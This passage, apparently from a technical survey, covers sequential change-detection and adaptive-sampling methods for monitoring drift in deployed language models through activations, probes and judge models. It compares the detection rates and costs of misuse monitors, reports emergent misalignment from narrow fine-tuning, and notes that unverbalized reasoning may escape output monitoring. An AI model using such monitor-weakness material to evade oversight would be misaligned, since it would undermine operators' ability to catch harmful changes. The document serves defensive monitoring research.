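Another extension computes a Shiryaev-Roberts statistic for each possible fault instead of each stream. Zhao and colleagues give the example of hot forming, the metalworking process that Xu and Mei also simulated. A shift in temperature also changes the material's flow stress, the workpiece's tension and its final dimension, whereas a shift in the holding force changes only tension and final dimension. A detector that treats the five variables separately cannot use these patterns.

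Zhao and colleagues define a failure mode as a joint distribution that all the streams would follow after a particular fault. Each failure mode has its own R, which the operator updates with the joint likelihood ratio of whatever streams were read:

R becomes (1 + R) × f_k(readings)/f₀(readings),

where f_k is the distribution under failure mode k. One reading can therefore count for or against several faults at once. If none of the readings bears on a fault, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its R rises by 1, as in TSSRP.

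To choose what to read next, the operator simulates readings from each of the few failure modes with the largest R. If the streams are independent under each fault, the operator sums each stream's simulated log-likelihood ratios and picks the q streams with the largest totals. Otherwise, a greedy search adds one stream at a time. This version draws simulated data, so its draws don't fade away as those in TSSRP do.

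The guarantee on the average run length has the same form, with the number of failure modes in place of the number of streams. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the statistic of the true failure mode exceeds that of any other given mode with probability tending to one over time, so the procedure can identify the fault as well as detect it. The theorem again gives no rate.

They tested it on 1,000 streams with a budget of ten and 50 possible faults, each affecting its own block of 20 streams. The average run length was 200.

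| Method | Average delay, shift of 0.8 | Average delay, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All streams observed, failure modes known | 2.5 | 13.7 |
| Failure-mode version of TSSRP | 26.5 | 112 |
| TSSRP | 61.2 | 125 |
| Compensated CUSUM | 75.5 | 165 |
| Failure-mode statistics, random sampling | 105 | 178 |
| Separate streams, random sampling | 200 | 200 |

Knowing the failure modes more than halved the delay for the larger shift but helped much less for the smaller one. Adaptive sampling was at least as important. With the same failure-mode statistics, random sampling took four times as long to detect a shift of 0.8. The delays of 200 for random sampling have almost no spread, which suggests the simulation cut off each run at 200 steps. If so, the true delays of the slower methods are longer than the table indicates, especially at a shift of 0.5.

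Zhao and colleagues also applied the methods to thermal video of a metal 3-D printer, in which hot spots can distort the finished part. Each frame had 8,591 pixels, and each method could observe only 200 of them. Four hot spots began at frames 77, 94, 150 and 162. The failure-mode version raised alarms at frames 79, 95, 152 and 162. TSSRP raised them at frames 80, 99, 156 and 164, at most six frames late. The compensated CUSUM missed the first three hot spots and detected the last at frame 165.

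Hot spots cover clusters of neighboring pixels, so they are easier to find than a shift in a single stream. They also occur only along the path of the printer's laser, so plausible failure modes could be defined without having seen the faults. An operator monitoring 10,000 activations could narrow the search in the same way by listing a few dozen faults and the activations each would shift, but an unlisted fault might not resemble any of the listed ones.

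## Other rules for choosing what to observe

An operator who always reads the most suspicious streams could ignore a quiet stream forever and miss any change in it, so every adaptive sampling rule needs a way to send the operator back to quiet streams. TSSRP adds 1 to the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic of every unread stream. Other rules add a different amount, choose some readings at random, or favor streams the operator knows little about.

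### A fixed bonus for waiting

Liu, Mei and Shi proposed the compensated CUSUM in 2015. The operator keeps a CUSUM for each stream and reads the q streams with the largest values. Each unread stream's CUSUM grows by a constant Δ at every step, so any stream left unread long enough will eventually be read.

Because CUSUM works on a logarithmic scale, this bonus grows much faster than the one in TSSRP. On that scale, a stream that has waited 1,000 requests has gained about log 1,000 = 6.9 under TSSRP. Waiting ten times as long adds only 2.3 to that, but it multiplies the compensated CUSUM's bonus by ten.

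The operator therefore has to keep Δ small. Before any change, a reading lowers a stream's CUSUM by μ²/2 on average, unless the CUSUM is already near zero, while each of the K − q unread streams gains Δ. If (K − q)Δ exceeds qμ²/2, the bonuses add more than the readings remove, and the CUSUMs climb until they cause a false alarm. The limit on Δ is about 0.0005 in the running example, but 0.125 in Zhang and Mei's simulation with 100 streams, a budget of ten and a shift of 1.5. A value that works on a small system could therefore cause constant false alarms on a large one. If Δ is close to zero, the operator leaves a stream when its CUSUM falls to about zero and moves to the one that has waited longest. This is almost the same as the cyclic rule.

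### Exploring at random

Under Gopalan and colleagues' ε-greedy rule, the operator chooses what to read at random with probability ε. Otherwise, the operator reads whatever would be most informative if the current best guess about the change were correct. That guess comes from a set of CUSUMs, one for each possible change, which the operator updates only with the random readings. A second set, updated only with the other readings, triggers the alarm.

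They simulated this rule with ε = 0.2, one reading per step and a single affected stream. The table gives the average delays in steps.

| Streams | Affected stream known | ε-greedy, all readings used for the guess | ε-greedy | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 98 | 112 | 306 |
| 15 | 31 | 129 | 158 | 460 |
| 20 | 31 | 163 | 196 | 616 |
| 25 | 31 | 191 | 253 | 764 |

The rule was also tested on sound recordings from four industrial machines, one of which developed a fault. Its detection delay was close to that of an oracle, but with only four machines there was little searching to do.

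Relying on random readings for the guess would be very slow with 10,000 streams. With ε = 0.2 and q = 10, the operator takes a random reading of the affected stream about once every 5,000 requests. The largest of 10,000 baseline CUSUMs is usually around 9, so the affected stream's CUSUM needs about 18 such readings to overtake it. That takes about 90,000 requests, or more than two hours, whereas the cyclic rule's search takes about four minutes.

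Veeravalli and colleagues criticize the theory behind the rule. Its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 160 because the lower bound contains a factor of 1/20 and the upper bound a factor of 8/(1 − ε). Their ratio is 160/(1 − ε), or 200 for ε = 0.2. This gap is due more to a loose proof than to a bad rule, since the simulated delays were only four to eight times the oracle's. However, the upper bound also includes the time to identify the affected stream, which Gopalan and colleagues put at the order of K⁵/(ε⁴μ⁸) without trying to tighten it. For 10,000 streams, a shift of one standard deviation and the same ε, that is more than 10²² steps, ignoring constants.

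A fixed ε also wastes the same share of readings however strong the evidence becomes. With ε = 0.2, the detection delay stays about 25% longer than the oracle's even as γ grows without limit.

Veeravalli and colleagues also argue that the delay can grow with the time before the change, because the guess uses data from the start of monitoring. Gopalan and colleagues found no such growth in their simulations. Both can be right. The typical head start of a wrong guess settles at a fixed level because CUSUMs reset at zero, but under Lorden's worst-case criterion, a longer period before the change allows a larger head start.

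### Estimating from a window

Veeravalli and colleagues' own procedure, the windowed Chernoff-CUSUM, limits the influence of old data by using only the last w readings to estimate which streams have changed. The operator then reads the stream in that set with the largest expected shift, except at a few steps in each window, when the operator reads a stream at random. The number of these random steps grows more slowly than w, so their share of the readings tends to zero as w grows.

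The alarm comes from a single CUSUM, which adds the log-likelihood ratio of each reading, computed with the estimate made just before it. Because the operator fixes both the estimate and the choice of stream before seeing the reading, a threshold of log γ still guarantees the average run length. Veeravalli and colleagues prove that the procedure is first-order optimal if w grows with γ, but more slowly than log γ.

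Unlike the cyclic rule, the procedure remains first-order optimal when the affected streams shift by different amounts. However, *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) states that it requires a search over sets of streams that grows exponentially with K. Ten streams have 1,023 possible sets of affected streams, and 10,000 streams have about 10^3,010.

The operator can avoid searching all 2^K sets if the streams are independent and their distributions are known. The log-likelihood ratio of a set is then the sum of its streams' contributions, so the best set contains every stream whose total contribution over the window is positive. Finding it takes only K checks. The search is a more serious obstacle when the streams are correlated.

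### Low regret does not mean a short delay

Huang and colleagues adapt a standard bandit method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, by using each reading's log-likelihood ratio as its reward. Researchers judge a bandit rule by its regret, the total reward the gambler loses by not always playing the best machine. After a change, the stream with the largest shift has the highest average reward, so a rule with low regret soon observes mostly that stream.

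Regret after the change translates directly into delay. If the operator never reset the total, it would reach log γ after about

(log γ + regret)/I

steps. For a shift of one standard deviation, reading an unaffected stream earns −0.5 on average instead of 0.5. That is a regret of 1, which adds two steps to the delay: one for the wasted reading and one to make up the lost evidence.

Before the change, minimizing regret can lead the operator to observe the wrong streams. A stream's average reward is then −μ²/2 per reading, where μ is the shift the operator is looking for. This is −0.005 for a stream with an expected shift of 0.1 and −0.5 for one with an expected shift of 1, so minimizing regret favors the stream that would provide the least information about a change. A standard UCB rule observes the other streams less and less often, about as many times between the 1,000th and 10,000th requests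 as between the 100,000th and the millionth. A fault can therefore go unnoticed for longer if the service has been running longer when the fault starts.

If the expected shifts were equal, this bias would disappear, but a few dozen readings after the change would still barely move an average that included months of earlier readings.

UCB-CUSUM, the procedure that Huang and colleagues propose, solves this problem by restarting the bandit rule every W steps. At each step the operator reads the stream with the highest value of

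average log-likelihood ratio since the restart + √(4v log W / N),

where N is the number of readings of that stream since the restart and v is the variance of the log-likelihood ratio, which is 1 for a shift of one standard deviation. The second term forces exploration. For W = 22, it is 3.5 after one reading and 1.8 after four. A stream with no readings since the restart has an infinite score, so each interval begins with one reading of every stream.

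The restart erases the averages and counts but keeps the evidence for an alarm. One version of the procedure adds all the readings to a single CUSUM. Another keeps a separate CUSUM for each stream, which makes it easier to adapt to unknown distributions. Both guarantee the average run length with a threshold of log γ.

### Lock-in

Huang and colleagues tested the cyclic rule and several others on ten streams in which two means rose by 0.1 and one rose by 1. A reading from either weakly affected stream provides a hundredth of the information that a reading from the strongly affected one does. Under the cyclic rule, if the total on a weakly affected stream starts to climb, the operator stays on that stream until the alarm, which takes about 2,760 readings when γ is one million, compared with 28 on the strongly affected stream. In this problem, called lock-in, the alarm is correct but late because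 the operator stayed on a weakly affected stream.

A visit to a weak stream leads to an alarm only about 7% of the time, compared with 53% for the strong one. In the order that Huang and colleagues used, the operator passes both weak streams between visits to the strong one. From a random starting point, the cyclic rule then locks onto a weak stream in about one run in six. These runs are so slow that they add about 470 steps to the average delay. They remain a hundred times slower than necessary however large γ becomes, so the rule is not first-order optimal here.

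Huang and colleagues averaged 200,000 simulated runs and found this order, from shortest delay to longest:

1. UCB-CUSUM with a single CUSUM
2. UCB-CUSUM with separate CUSUMs, only slightly slower
3. The windowed Chernoff-CUSUM
4. Strict rotation with a single CUSUM
5. The cyclic rule

The ranking was the same for all four types of distribution tested. The windowed Chernoff-CUSUM needed the most computation, but no method took more than a few microseconds per step.

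The result is good evidence that lock-in matters, but the experiment was a hard test for the cyclic rule and perhaps an easy one for the others. Strict rotation with a single CUSUM can detect the change only if the total rises over a full round. If the detector had been set for a shift of 1 in each of the seven unaffected streams, those streams would have subtracted 3.5 per round, far more than the 0.51 that the affected streams added. Strict rotation did well, which suggests that the detectors were set for much smaller shifts in those seven streams. If so, their settings already contained strong information about which streams to observe.

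The comparison also leaves out TSSRP. When only one stream changes, as in the running example, a rule cannot lock onto a weaker affected stream, so the ranking might differ.

### Testing the guarantees on numbers

Huang and colleagues prove that UCB-CUSUM is first-order optimal. Their bound on the worst-case delay is

W + W(b + c(1 + √b)) / [WI − Σ(3Δₐ + 16 log W/Δₐ)],

where b = log γ, c is an unspecified constant, and Δₐ is now the regret from one reading of stream a. The sum runs over the streams with positive regret. An operator who read only the best stream would gain WI on average between restarts, and the sum limits how much of this exploration can lose. The bound is meaningful only if the gain exceeds the possible loss.

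With ten streams, one of which shifts by one standard deviation, each of the other nine has a regret of 1. The condition becomes

0.5W > 9(3 + 16 log W).

At W = 1,000 the left side is 500 and the right side is about 1,020. The left side is larger only when W exceeds about 2,281. Below that, the bound provides no information about the delay.

The theorem also requires W to be small compared with log γ, which is 13.8 for an average run length of one million requests. For log γ even to reach 2,281, the average run length would have to be about 10^990 requests, so no operator could satisfy both conditions.

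The procedure may still work well, because the regret bound is pessimistic. In simulations, Huang and colleagues set W to 8 log b, rounded up, which is only 22 steps at an average run length of one million. UCB-CUSUM ranked first with these short windows, so the evidence for using it on a small number of streams comes from the simulations.

Such short windows would not work with 10,000 streams. An operator taking one reading per request would restart before reading any stream twice, so the averages would never influence the choice. Even if the operator chose among unread streams at random, 9,999 out of 10,000 readings would come from unaffected streams and pull a single CUSUM down. Separate CUSUMs could detect the change, but only after about 280,000 requests. The bound would be meaningful only with a window of about five million requests, or five days of traffic.

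The proof for the windowed Chernoff-CUSUM has a similar problem. When one of K streams changes, Veeravalli and colleagues' bound on the probability of choosing the wrong stream is (K − 1)ρ^m, where m is the number of random readings per window and

ρ = 1 − 2(1 − e^(−μ²/8))/K.

For ten streams and a shift of one standard deviation, the bound is below 1 only if each window includes at least 93 random readings. For 10,000 streams, each window needs about 390,000. In their simulations, Veeravalli and colleagues used windows of 10 and 20 steps with a single random reading in each. The longer window gave shorter delays when γ was large, and its delay approached that of a cyclic rule that was already reading the strongest stream when the change occurred.

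### Exploration that fades

Kartzman and colleagues avoid the permanent cost of ε-greedy exploration by reducing it as evidence accumulates. Their rule uses a generalized likelihood ratio, so the operator needs to know only the baseline. It assumes that a single stream changes. At each step, the operator explores at random with probability

min(1, K/s^(1/3)),

where s is the number of steps since the estimated change point. Otherwise, the operator reads the stream with the strongest evidence of a change. After a real change, the estimated change point settles down, s grows and exploration fades.

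In simulations with ten streams and a shift of one standard deviation, the detection delay varied by less than 1% between a change at the start and one after 100,000 steps. Kartzman and colleagues prove that the extra delay from exploration grows only as the two-thirds power of the total delay, so its share of the total tends to zero as the total grows. They describe the rule as approximately first-order optimal, partly because they analyze a change at the start instead of the worst possible change point.

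This share falls slowly. At a threshold of 1,000, the simulated delay was 3.0 times the theoretical minimum. At 10,000, it was still 1.68 times the minimum, at about 33,600 steps compared with 20,000. Random readings of unaffected streams account for almost all of this difference, according to the formula for the exploration probability. Both thresholds are far too high for practical use, since even the lower one corresponds to an average run length of around 10^434 steps.

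At a realistic threshold, the rule may never stop sampling at random. The exploration probability stays at 1 until s exceeds K³, which is 1,000 steps for ten streams. When γ is one million, random sampling would detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 280 steps, so the alarm would usually come before the operator made any adaptive choice. With 10,000 streams, the random phase would last 10¹² requests, or about 2,700 years of traffic in the running example.

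### Learning about several locations from one reading

All these searches are long because observing one stream gives no information about the others. FAST, which Liu and colleagues built for curves and images, uses the tendency of nearby points to change together. It represents each curve or image as a combination of localized patterns and assumes that a change affects only a few of them. It estimates the size of the change in each pattern from the last w steps using the lasso, a regression method that sets small effects to zero. The operator chooses points using an optimistic version of this estimate, which is larger for uncertain patterns, and so tends to choose points in poorly explored areas.

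In the wildfire test, 100 patterns described an image of 4,088 points. The operator took ten readings per image, and so had as many readings as patterns after ten images. This helps explain how FAST matched the oracle's delay. The alarm came more than six hours before the first confirmed human sighting of the fire.

An exact search for the best ten points out of 4,088 has about 3.6 × 10²⁹ possible sets to consider. FAST can instead add one point at a time, which takes at most about 41,000 evaluations. Liu and colleagues prove first-order optimality only for the exact search. For the faster version, they prove that the delay is at most 1/c times the minimum as γ grows. Because c is at most 0.63, this guarantee allows a delay of at least about 1.6 times the minimum. They acknowledge that their way of scoring sets does not automatically satisfy the conditions for the guarantee.

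Their theorem also requires the window to be small compared with log γ. The simulations did not meet this condition, because the windows were 10 to 20 steps long and the average run length was 200, which makes log γ 5.3. Liu and colleagues found that shorter windows made the estimates unstable, while much longer ones kept too many readings from before the change.

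## Which quantities inside a model are worth observing

Search time is proportional to the number of streams on the operator's list, so a better list can save more time than a better sampling rule. The theory also suggests how to rank candidates for the list. Suppose one reading of a quantity costs c and provides information I after the change. Collecting enough evidence for an alarm takes about (log γ)/I readings, which cost

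(log γ) × c/I.

With a fixed sum to spend on each request, the operator detects the change soonest by reading the quantity with the largest ratio I/c.

Once a quantity is cheap enough to read on every request, its ratio stops mattering, because any money left over can only buy readings of other quantities, even if their ratios are worse. The value of I depends on the change as well as the quantity, so a quantity that the change doesn't shift has an I of zero, whatever it costs to read.

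I grows with the square of a Gaussian shift, so an instrument that uses 10,000 times as much of the monitoring budget as another is worth using only if the shift it shows is at least 100 times as large, measured in standard deviations.

### What the budget pays for

The model computes its activations anyway, so the operator only has to copy, store and score them. In a model with 5,376 activations per layer, the 10,000 streams of the running example fit within two layers' activations at a single token. Khatri's library copies each number in four bytes, so the streams take up 40 kilobytes per request and 40 gigabytes per day. The operator could avoid storing the readings by updating 10,000 CUSUMs and then discarding them. A budget of ten streams is therefore unrealistically tight for activations at a single token. An operator who read all 10,000 would detect the shift in about 42 requests instead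 of 2,600.

The budget is a constraint if the operator wants to record every layer at every token. A request of 1,000 tokens in a 60-layer model produces 60,000 rows, or about 1.3 gigabytes. A million such requests a day would produce about 1.3 petabytes of data daily.

Output probabilities are also easy to observe. A language model computes a score for every possible next token before choosing one, and the usual extension points of serving software already expose these scores, but not the activations in earlier layers. A probability also provides more information than the outcome drawn from it. If the refusal rate doubles from 2% to 4%, an operator who counts refusals needs about 1,700 requests to collect 13.8 units of evidence. If the operator instead repeats one test prompt and reads the probability of a refusal, a single reading could show the move from 0.02 to 0.04, as long as the probability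 barely varies between runs. However, this covers only one prompt.

Probes add little computation but can still slow a model down. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the effect of one probe on a model running on four GPUs. Their Iris Cyber Probe has about 350,000 parameters, while the model uses about 23 billion for each token. When the probe shared a GPU with the model and 64 users were active, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

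Clients in that test released each token only after the probe had scored it. A drift monitor doesn't need to hold text back, so it can run alongside generation, as Khatri's library allows, and read only every second or every tenth token.

Training the probe may take more resources than running it. Alfano and colleagues used over a million labeled passages, each judged by a language model in several calls, and detection was still improving at that dataset size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits formulas to small models and uses them to predict, for a larger model, whether adding labels or increasing model size would reach a target error with fewer resources.

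Graded behaviour is the most expensive of these quantities to observe, because a second language model, called a judge, has to read the conversation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a judge as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of the service. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) breaks the cost down into tokens read and tokens written, each multiplied by its price, and prices differ about tenfold between classes of model. For a conversation of 20 messages with 500 tokens each, a judge reads 10,000 tokens if it reads each message once, and 105,000 if it rereads the whole conversation after every message.

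### Probes and judges on the same scale

A cheaper monitor can be more accurate than an expensive one. On long conversations in which an AI agent used tools, the Iris probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, and a judge based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues had set each to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. *Beyond Linear Probes* also found that probes beat several much larger judges, in experiments it calls preliminary.

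On isolated requests, however, the judges did better at low false positive rates. At a stricter setting, the probe flagged 67.6% of harmful requests and 2.00% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 flagged 57.6% and 0.13%.

These rates determine how much information each flag provides about drift. Suppose harmful requests double from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000:

| Instrument | Flag rate before | Flag rate after | Information per request | Requests needed, (log γ)/I |
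|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | 2.07% | 2.13% | 0.00001 | 1.3 million |
| Kimi K3 judge | 0.19% | 0.24% | 0.00008 | 170,000 |

The judge provides about eight times as much information as the probe, even though it misses more harmful requests. When the behaviour is this rare, about 97% of the probe's flags are false positives, which obscure the change. The judge's advantage is uncertain because its 0.13% false positive rate is based on one false positive in 750 requests. With three false positives, it would provide less than half as much information.

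The probe is still far better value. Kramár and colleagues studied a different probe and judge, and found that the judge cost more than 10,000 times as much as the probe. At that ratio, the probe here would provide over 1,000 times as much information for the same money. The operator could also give the detector the probe's raw score, which contains information that a yes-or-no flag discards.

### Paying for the better instrument only when needed

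An operator can also combine an instrument that uses few resources with one that uses more. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) considers an observer who chooses one of several "experiments" at each step. The experiments differ in quality and in the resources they use. Each of the better ones has a cap on the share of steps that may use it before the change, but the cap doesn't apply afterward.

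Their algorithm for two experiments keeps one running total:

1. Start at zero and take readings from the expensive experiment, adding their log-likelihood ratios, for as long as the total stays positive.
2. If the total passes the threshold, raise the alarm.
3. If the total falls below zero, multiply the shortfall by a chosen factor and switch to the cheap experiment. The enlarged shortfall is the new floor, below which the total cannot fall.
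4. When the total climbs back above zero, or after a maximum number of cheap readings, reset it to zero and return to the expensive experiment.

Suppose the total falls to −0.4 and the factor is 5. The low-resource readings then start from −2. If the change has happened and shifts the low-resource experiment by 0.75 standard deviations, each reading adds 0.28 on average, and the total returns to zero after about seven readings. If nothing has changed, the total tends to stay near the floor, so the high-resource experiment goes unused for longer. Raising the factor exponentially reduces use of the high-resource experiment.

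Lubenia and Banerjee prove that the delay exceeds that of a CUSUM on the best experiment by at most a constant as γ grows. They assume that every experiment can detect the change, so the observer never has to search for one that can.

In a language model service, the cheap experiment could be a probe score and the expensive one a judge. If the probe did not respond to the change, the maximum number of probe readings would limit the extra delay. With a maximum of 1,000 and a shift of one standard deviation in the judge's score, that delay would be about 1,400 requests, by the same arithmetic as for failed visits under the cyclic rule. The algorithm extends to any number of experiments, so the operator could add human review as a third level after the judge.

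Kramár and colleagues combine the two instruments differently, in a cascade that sends the language model only the requests on which the probe's score is inconclusive. Sending it 8% of requests gave a lower error than either instrument alone, though the error bars were wide. If a cascade is used to monitor drift, the language model needs its own baseline, because the requests it receives are not a random sample of traffic.

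### The coordinates in which a change is sparse

Whether a change is sparse can depend on which quantities the operator monitors. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called MLP neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. If one neuron's average activation rises, an operator who monitors neurons sees a sparse change. But the residual stream moves along that neuron's vector, which usually shifts thousands of coordinates slightly, so an operator who monitors those coordinates sees a dense change.

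Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not natural units for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few learned features from a large set. Reading one feature takes about as much computation as running one linear probe, so reading tens of thousands takes about as much as running tens of thousands of probes.

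In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this view of neurons. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. If the estimate is roughly right, an operator should treat the two poles as separate streams, because a rise in both could leave the neuron's average unchanged.

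Anthropic has since published results that point the same way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. But a neuron can still contribute to unrelated topics on different occasions. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name John both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A monitor averages over many requests, so a rise in this neuron's average activity could come from more questions about either topic.

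Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of coordinates as the features of sparse autoencoders. An operator could therefore monitor neurons directly, without training or running an autoencoder.

It is less clear how sparse neurons are in absolute terms. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse and predictable. According to a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model chosen for each token, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose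 about twentyfold.

All this work concerns how many neurons a model uses on one input, not how many a fault would shift. An update could shift thousands of neurons in a model that uses only a few on each token. Even a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. If exactly one shifted by one standard deviation, an operator who read them all would need about 26 more readings than one who knew which neuron had shifted. If the operator instead read ten at a time with the cyclic rule, the search would take about 120,000 requests, or nearly three hours.

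### What fine-tuning does to activations

The most direct evidence about changes comes from comparing models before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on narrow subjects. It runs 10,000 ordinary web texts through each fine-tuned model and its original, and averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

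The average difference reflected the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. When the experimenters added its average difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "a cozy cat coffee". An AI agent that could use the differences was over 30 times better at identifying training details than agents that could only chat with the models.

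This is close to what the theory assumes, a constant shift in one direction that is present even on unrelated requests. But it would be harder to detect in live traffic. The experiment took the difference between two models' activations on the same text, which removes the variation between texts, and then averaged 10,000 of these differences. In live traffic, the shift may be small compared with the ordinary variation between requests. Mixing ordinary training data into the fine-tuning also removed most of the shift, so broader updates may produce a much smaller one.

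Other comparisons find changes in individual learned features linked to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. In an example from OpenAI, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice was asked to brainstorm ten ideas. Its first suggestion was robbing a bank, while the original model's was freelance work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares learned features before and after such fine-tuning, and attributes the bad behaviour to features that represent personas. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports features that became stronger in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen models.

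Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This is encouraging for monitoring because it suggests that an operator could list some likely directions of change in advance.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warns against equating directions with concepts. He trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it to the activations. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but together steer toward an unrelated one. His experiments alter activations rather than read them, and he accepts that linear probes work well, so his results cast more doubt on what a shift along a direction means than on whether a monitor can detect it.

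### Coordinates, projections and aimed probes

If the direction of a change is unknown, the operator could combine all K streams into one number instead of searching them. A random projection does this by giving each stream a fixed sign s, either +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss:

y = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_K x_K)/√K.

If the streams are independent, y has a baseline mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When one stream shifts by μ, y shifts by only μ/√K, so the information falls from μ²/2 to μ²/(2K).

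In the running example, y shifts by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The operator doesn't know whether it will rise or fall, so needs a CUSUM for each direction. With an average run length of one million, the pair takes about 73,000 requests to detect the change, compared with about 26,000 for the cyclic rule with one reading per request. The projection provides a ten-thousandth of the information but takes less than three times as long, because it needs no search.

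For a dense change, the result depends on the signs. Suppose every stream rises by 0.1 standard deviations. If all the signs are +1, the shifts add up and y rises by 10 standard deviations, which is obvious on the first request. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel and y typically moves by about 0.1 standard deviations, no more than any single stream. In general, a random projection carries information equal, on average, to the sum of the squared shifts divided by 2K, the same as a stream chosen at random. A projection is better than single streams only if its weights match the change.

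We can choose a probe's weights to match a suspected change. For a vector of expected shifts δ and a baseline covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are Σ⁻¹δ. The resulting score has information δᵀΣ⁻¹δ/2, as much as all K streams together. If the streams are independent and the true change differs from the suspected one, the probe's shift shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true change. The table gives approximate detection times when the total shift is one standard deviation.

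| What the operator reads on each request | Requests to detection |
|---|---|
| One random projection | 73,000 |
| Ten streams, cyclic rule | 2,600 |
| One probe, cosine of 0.1 | 1,500 |
| One probe, cosine of 0.5 | 86 |
| All 10,000 streams | 42 |
| One probe, perfect aim | 24 |

A probe can beat the search even when it is poorly aligned with the drift. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, but a random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.01. The operator could also use the budget for ten probes, one for each of ten suspected faults. If the probes are perfectly aligned, this adds only about five requests to the delay, because the threshold rises by log 10.

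The direction is hard to find before the fault occurs. One could fine-tune a copy of the model to have the suspected fault, then use the average difference between the two models' activations as the probe's weights. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such copies may be unrealistic, since much of the difference disappears when the training data is more varied. The probe might then measure a side effect of the narrow training instead of the fault.

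### Outputs first or internals first

Xie would start with prompts, responses, tool results and feedback, which users and auditors can observe. The scores to monitor could include human corrections, the consistency of retrieved documents, or error rates for particular groups. Xie treats internal representations as "optional refinements".

Lack of access, one of Xie's two reasons, is a serious obstacle for customers and outside auditors, but not for a company that runs its own model. The other reason, that internals are specific to one model, is a problem for everyone. Duan describes activation monitors as tied to the geometry of one version of a model, and fine-tuning often made his frozen probes much less accurate. But a count of refusals means the same thing before and after an update. The operator can also use stored text to investigate new questions later. Rerunning the model on that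 text can recover activations that nobody saved, if the operator has kept the old weights and the fault was not in the serving system.

Observing a model's internals can speed up detection, because one reading of the shifted activation gives about as much information as refusal data from sixty requests. It can also reveal what the text leaves out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports internal reasoning and reactions that do not appear in a model's output.

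In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects monitoring of outputs and written reasoning to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are good evidence that monitoring outputs alone can miss something, but they don't establish that a harmful change would produce a large shift in any particular activation, as the speed argument requires.

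An operator with access to both a model's outputs and its internals can monitor both with little added delay. Splitting the false-alarm allowance equally between them raises each threshold by log 2, or 0.69. This adds less than two readings to the delay in detecting the shifted activation, and fewer than 90 requests to the delay in detecting a refusal rate that doubles from 2% to 4%.

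## Dependent observations and changing traffic

The delays and run lengths calculated so far treat readings as independent over time. Readings from a language model are not, because tokens in a request share a context, messages in a conversation share a history, and the mix of users changes with the hour. High readings therefore tend to cluster, and a cluster raises CUSUM's total just as a real change would.

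### How autocorrelation causes false alarms

Suppose each baseline reading of a stream equals half the previous reading plus independent noise, scaled so that the readings' standard deviation is still 1. This is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Its autocorrelation, the correlation between readings a given number of steps apart, is 0.5 at lag one and halves with each additional step.

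After a reading of 2, the next reading averages 1 instead of 0. If the operator is looking for a shift of one standard deviation, its likelihood ratio averages about 2.4, but the guarantees on average run length require an average of 1. In the gambling interpretation, the bets now favor the gamblers, who can reach a million pounds even if the model hasn't changed.

The damage depends on the long-run variance, which *Open-end nonparametric sequential change-point detection based on the retrospective CUSUM statistic* (2020) defines as the sum of a stream's covariances at all lags, forward and backward. Here it is

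1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3,

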